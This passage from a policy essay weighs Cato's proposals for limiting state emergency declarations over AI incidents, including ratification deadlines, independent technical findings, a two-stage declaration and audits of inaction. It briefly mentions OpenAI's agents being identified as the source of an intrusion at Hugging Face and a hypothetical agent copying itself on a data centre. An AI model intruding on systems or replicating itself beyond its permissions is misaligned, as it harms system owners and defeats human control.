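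Cato worries mainly about the wording of state law. Legislators wrote many emergency statutes for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and often included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property once they declare an emergency. Some might use all of these powers in response to an AI incident, including ones that have little to do with it.

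The argument draws on Covid-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to limit declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. All of this happened after governors had used the powers, which Cato says made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan. It wants legislatures to write the rules for AI now:

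- A governor should need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety, or a company's internal warning that nobody else has examined, shouldn't be enough.
- A declaration should lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

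The June order against Anthropic, although federal, shows why independent findings matter, because outsiders still can't tell whether it was a false alarm.

### Would narrow triggers cost too much time?

In response to worries about speed, Cato says none of its proposals would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of the rules on ratification, renewal and expiry, which apply only after a declaration. It is doubtful for the first rule, which would make a governor wait for an independent finding.

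The wait could be long. The first outside analyses of the Hugging Face intrusion appeared 37 days after OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. A quick finding would need far less detail than those analyses, but even a few hours is a long time if an agent is copying itself. Under Cato's own example of a suitable trigger, an AI system that disrupts the power grid, leaders would have to wait until the grid had already been disrupted.

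Its limits on powers carry a similar risk. Most governors will never have a good reason to commandeer a data centre, but that might be the only power that helps if an AI agent is running there and the owner refuses to disconnect it.

A two-stage declaration would deal with much of this. The governor could declare a provisional emergency at once by giving written reasons to believe that severe harm was close, and could use it only to preserve records and suspend a named system. It would end after a fixed period, such as 48 hours, unless an independent body found that the danger was probably real, and the governor would get wider powers only after that finding. A governor could still misuse the provisional period, for instance to disrupt a company's product launch, so the company should be able to go to court immediately and claim compensation for a suspension made in bad faith.

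### Remedies for both kinds of error

Independent findings make it harder for leaders to invent or ignore an emergency, provided the findings really are independent. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, studied the damage assessments that FEMA staff make before the president decides on disaster aid. They used a computer model of river flow to estimate how badly each county had flooded, then compared the estimates with FEMA's list of counties needing help.

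After an average flood, a county was 4 percentage points less likely to be on the list if its support for the president was one standard deviation lower. The bias disappeared in the most severe floods. It also seemed to be significantly smaller when a career civil servant rather than a political appointee oversaw the assessment. The data cover only disasters that the president declared, so the bias in rejected cases could be larger or smaller. But the data suggest that assessments can be biased even if a leader doesn't pressure the experts, because staff may anticipate what the leader wants. The head of an AI testing body should therefore have a fixed term and be able to publish findings without a minister's approval.

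Leaders should also publish their reasons, including when they decline to act. A duty to explain every decision not to declare would produce hundreds of pointless statements, so it could apply only when the technical body has formally recommended a declaration. The leader would have, say, a week to accept the advice or publicly explain why not, with secret details in a separate note to legislators. This might make the technical body more cautious, because a recommendation would start a public argument. Such a duty would still have been useful in 2014, when outsiders couldn't see why WHO was waiting.

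Automatic expiry works against declarations that last too long, but only if renewal is a real decision. Suppose that an unjustified emergency lapses every *d* days unless the legislature renews it, and that each time there is a probability *r* that it does. The expected length is:

*d* / (1 − *r*).

An emergency that legislators must renew every 14 days lasts 28 days on average if they renew it half the time, and 140 days if they renew it nine times in ten. Renewal can become routine. The US president alone can renew a national emergency each year, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

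Cato's demand for new evidence at each renewal is therefore at least as important as its 14-day limit. A vote also requires a legislature that can meet. The Texas legislature holds a regular session only every other year, so such a state would need a way to call members back or let them vote remotely. Otherwise a declaration could lapse during a real emergency because legislators couldn't vote to renew it.

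None of these deadlines helps if a leader never declares, and reviews usually miss that error too. PPD-41 requires a review only after a coordination group dissolves, so the requirement doesn't cover a decision not to form one. Each year, an auditor could randomly select ten cases in which officials received a serious warning and took no action, and publish what the officials knew and when. The auditor would need protection from dismissal, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.
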